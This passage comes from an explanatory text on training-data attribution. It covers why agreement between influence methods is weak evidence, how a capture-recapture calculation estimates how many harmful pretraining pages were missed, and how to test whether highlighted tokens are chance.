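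Low agreement means at least some methods miss documents that others rank highly, but it doesn't show which methods are right. High agreement is also weak evidence when the methods share a flaw. Two gradient methods that average over a whole page will both tend to miss the harmful sentence in the tomato thread, so their agreement that the page is harmless is little evidence that it is.

### Missed passages and chance highlights

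In real data, a developer can measure a method's precision by reading the passages it flags, but cannot measure its recall, because nobody knows how many harmful passages it missed. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments, which was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they expect that they missed sequences more influential than any they found.

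Comparing the results of two methods that work in different ways gives a rough estimate of how many harmful pages both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second sample. Suppose one method finds 40 pages that readers confirm as harmful, a second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second method found 30 percent of the first method's pages. If it finds 30 percent of all harmful pages, there are 100 in total, and the two methods together have missed 42. The estimate is too low if the same pages are hard for both methods to find, and it doesn't count pages that neither method could ever find.

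Highlighted tokens raise the opposite problem, because some token always scores highest. Among 512 scores of independent noise, the highest is on average about three standard deviations above the mean, and a reader can usually think of a reason that word might matter. One check that needs little compute is to score the same text against unrelated queries. If the same tokens score highest each time, the highlighting reflects the text or the method and has little to do with the behaviour under investigation. Tokens that score highly for the right query alone are better candidates, but only a retraining test can show whether the model learned the behaviour from them.
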